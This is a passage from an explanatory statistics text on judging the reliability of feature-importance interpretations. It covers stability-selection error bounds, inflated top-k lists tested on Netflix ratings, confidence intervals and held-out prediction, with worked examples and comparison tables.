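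Exchangeability is the more doubtful assumption. In the simulation with $x_3$, setting $q = 10$ and $\pi = 0.9$ would give a limit of $100/(0.8 \times 200) = 0.63$ false selections. But the lasso nearly always selects $x_3$, so that feature alone would account for about one false selection. The theorem doesn't apply because the lasso is far more likely to select $x_3$ than the other irrelevant features.

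Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound using simulated outcomes and features from two real genetic datasets, where exchangeability probably fails. They set $\pi = 0.6$ and $q = \sqrt{0.8p}$, and report that the number of false selections stayed well controlled. They give the limit as 2.5, although their formula gives $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for these settings. The result is encouraging but covers only two sets of features.

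### Fewer assumptions and a weaker claim

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes both assumptions about the selection method. The original theorem also averages over every possible half-sample, which is impractical because 1,000 patients have about $10^{299}$ of them. Shah and Samworth's version uses both halves of each random split, and its bound holds for any number of splits, even one.

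Their bound covers features that the method rarely selects, whether or not these are irrelevant. Let $L_\theta$ be the set of features with at most a probability $\theta$ of selection in a sample of half the original size. The expected number of these features in the final list is at most

$$\frac{\theta}{2\pi - 1} \times \text{the expected number of them that one half-sample selects}.$$

With $\theta = 0.03$, $\pi = 0.9$ and 30 features per half-sample, this is at most $0.0375 \times 30$, or about 1.1 again. But $x_3$ doesn't count as an error here, because the lasso selects it too often for it to be in $L_\theta$. Without the assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the final list contains few features that the method would rarely select in other samples. Shah and Samworth accept this, and argue that a precise definition of "signal" and "noise" features doesn't help in understanding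 the procedure.

The limit is much tighter under a mild assumption about the share of splits in which both halves select a given rarely selected feature. If the distribution of this share has a single peak for each such feature, the limit in the example falls from 1.1 to about 0.39 with 50 splits. An analyst can then lower the cut-off and keep more features at the same error limit.

Faletto and Bien prove similar bounds for groups of features. In Shah and Samworth's form, these bounds limit how many rarely selected groups enter the final list. A group of 100 irrelevant features with a selection frequency of 95% isn't rarely selected, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

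### Longer lists for near-ties

Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, make top-$k$ lists more stable by letting them grow when scores are close. They define stability by removing one observation at a time. A procedure has top-$k$ stability $\delta$ if, in every possible dataset, the old and new lists share at least $k$ items for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the removals. For an ordinary top-ten list, removing a patient fails this test if it swaps the features in tenth and eleventh place, because the two lists then share only nine.

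Their inflated top-$k$ list always includes the usual $k$ items. It adds another item if changing the scores by a total distance of less than $\varepsilon$ could put that item in the top $k$ with a margin of $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$. If only one item is close to the cut-off, the list adds it when its score is within $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$, or about $0.71\varepsilon$, of the $k$th score. Suppose $k = 10$ and the tenth, eleventh and twelfth features have scores of 0.0301, 0.0299 and 0.0280. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the allowed gap is about 0.0007, so the list includes the eleventh feature but not the twelfth.

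The inflated list has top-$k$ stability $\delta$ provided that removing one observation moves the scores by less than $\varepsilon$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the observations. This guarantee holds for any data distribution, any number of items and any gaps between the scores. Analysts can make bounded scores stable enough by bagging, which averages them over many random samples of the data. For bagged scores, $\varepsilon^2\delta$ is proportional to $1/n$, so halving $\varepsilon$ at the same $\delta$ requires four times as many observations. Liang and colleagues also prove that no comparable rule returns exactly $k$ items more often.

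They tested the method on film ratings from Netflix by drawing 1,000 users at random, 100 separate times, and listing the 20 films with the highest scores:

| Result | Ordinary top 20 | Inflated top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that left fewer than 20 films in common, average | 12.1% | 0.9% |
| The same, in the worst sample | 85.3% | 3.8% |
| Average Jaccard similarity | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Average length of the list | 20 | 21.2 |

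Adding about one film to the list removed most of the instability. The Jaccard similarity hardly changed because ordinary lists that failed the test usually still shared most of their films.

Removing one person in 1,000 changes the data far less than a 70% split does, so a list that passes this test could still change a great deal when the analyst drops 300 patients. The guarantee also can't show whether the list is right about the population, because the theorem assumes nothing about where the data came from. The alphabetical script's top ten would satisfy the theorem perfectly if the script gave its features fixed, well-separated scores.

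### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval for a feature's importance does refer to the population. If its assumptions hold, a 95% interval contains the population value in 95% of fresh samples. The interval can lead to a very different conclusion from a stability score. For example, the coefficient for weekday alcohol consumption in Ma and Zhang's student data kept its sign in 97% of random splits, but its 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.2, which includes zero.

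Gan and colleagues recommend adding confidence intervals or p-values to stability tests, including methods for selective inference, which adjust for how the analyst chose the feature. An ordinary interval is misleading if the analyst chose the feature for its high score. For example, if an analyst picks the strongest of 20 independent, irrelevant features, its ordinary 95% interval will exclude zero 64% of the time.

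Intervals don't correct for a wrong model. In the example with U-shaped risk, the linear model's coefficient for blood pressure would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.2. That interval is right for the slope of the best straight line, but it doesn't show how much blood pressure matters.

### Prediction on held-out data

Allen and colleagues also consider whether an interpretation helps to predict new data. The analyst selects features on the training part, fits a model using only those features, and measures its error on the test part. They regard this and consistency with prior knowledge as separate aspects of reliability that stability doesn't measure.

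Held-out prediction also has limits. Allen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how small the prediction error must be to validate a set of features, and that some interpretations have no obvious prediction task. A single split also leaves less data for discovery, and another split might give a different result. Repeated splits at least show this variation, because each one gives both an interpretation and a test error.

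The two checks catch different mistakes:

| Interpretation | Stable? | Predicts new data well? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first ten features in alphabetical order matter most | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Age matters more than blood pressure (linear model) | Yes | No | No |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ all matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| One particular proxy for $Z$ matters most | No | Yes | No |
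| The group of proxies matters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the blood pressure example, the linear model explains about 8% of the variance among new patients, while a model that allows curves can explain up to 69%. The gap shows that the linear model misses something important, so its ranking isn't trustworthy.

Held-out error doesn't reveal the mistake about $x_3$, because one unnecessary feature barely affects the predictions. A better check is to drop each selected feature in turn and refit the model. With $\rho = 0.6$ and a large sample, dropping $x_3$ leaves the mean squared error at 0.25, while dropping $x_1$ raises it to 0.69. Dropping any one of the ten proxies barely changes the error, so the analyst has to drop the whole group to see that it matters.
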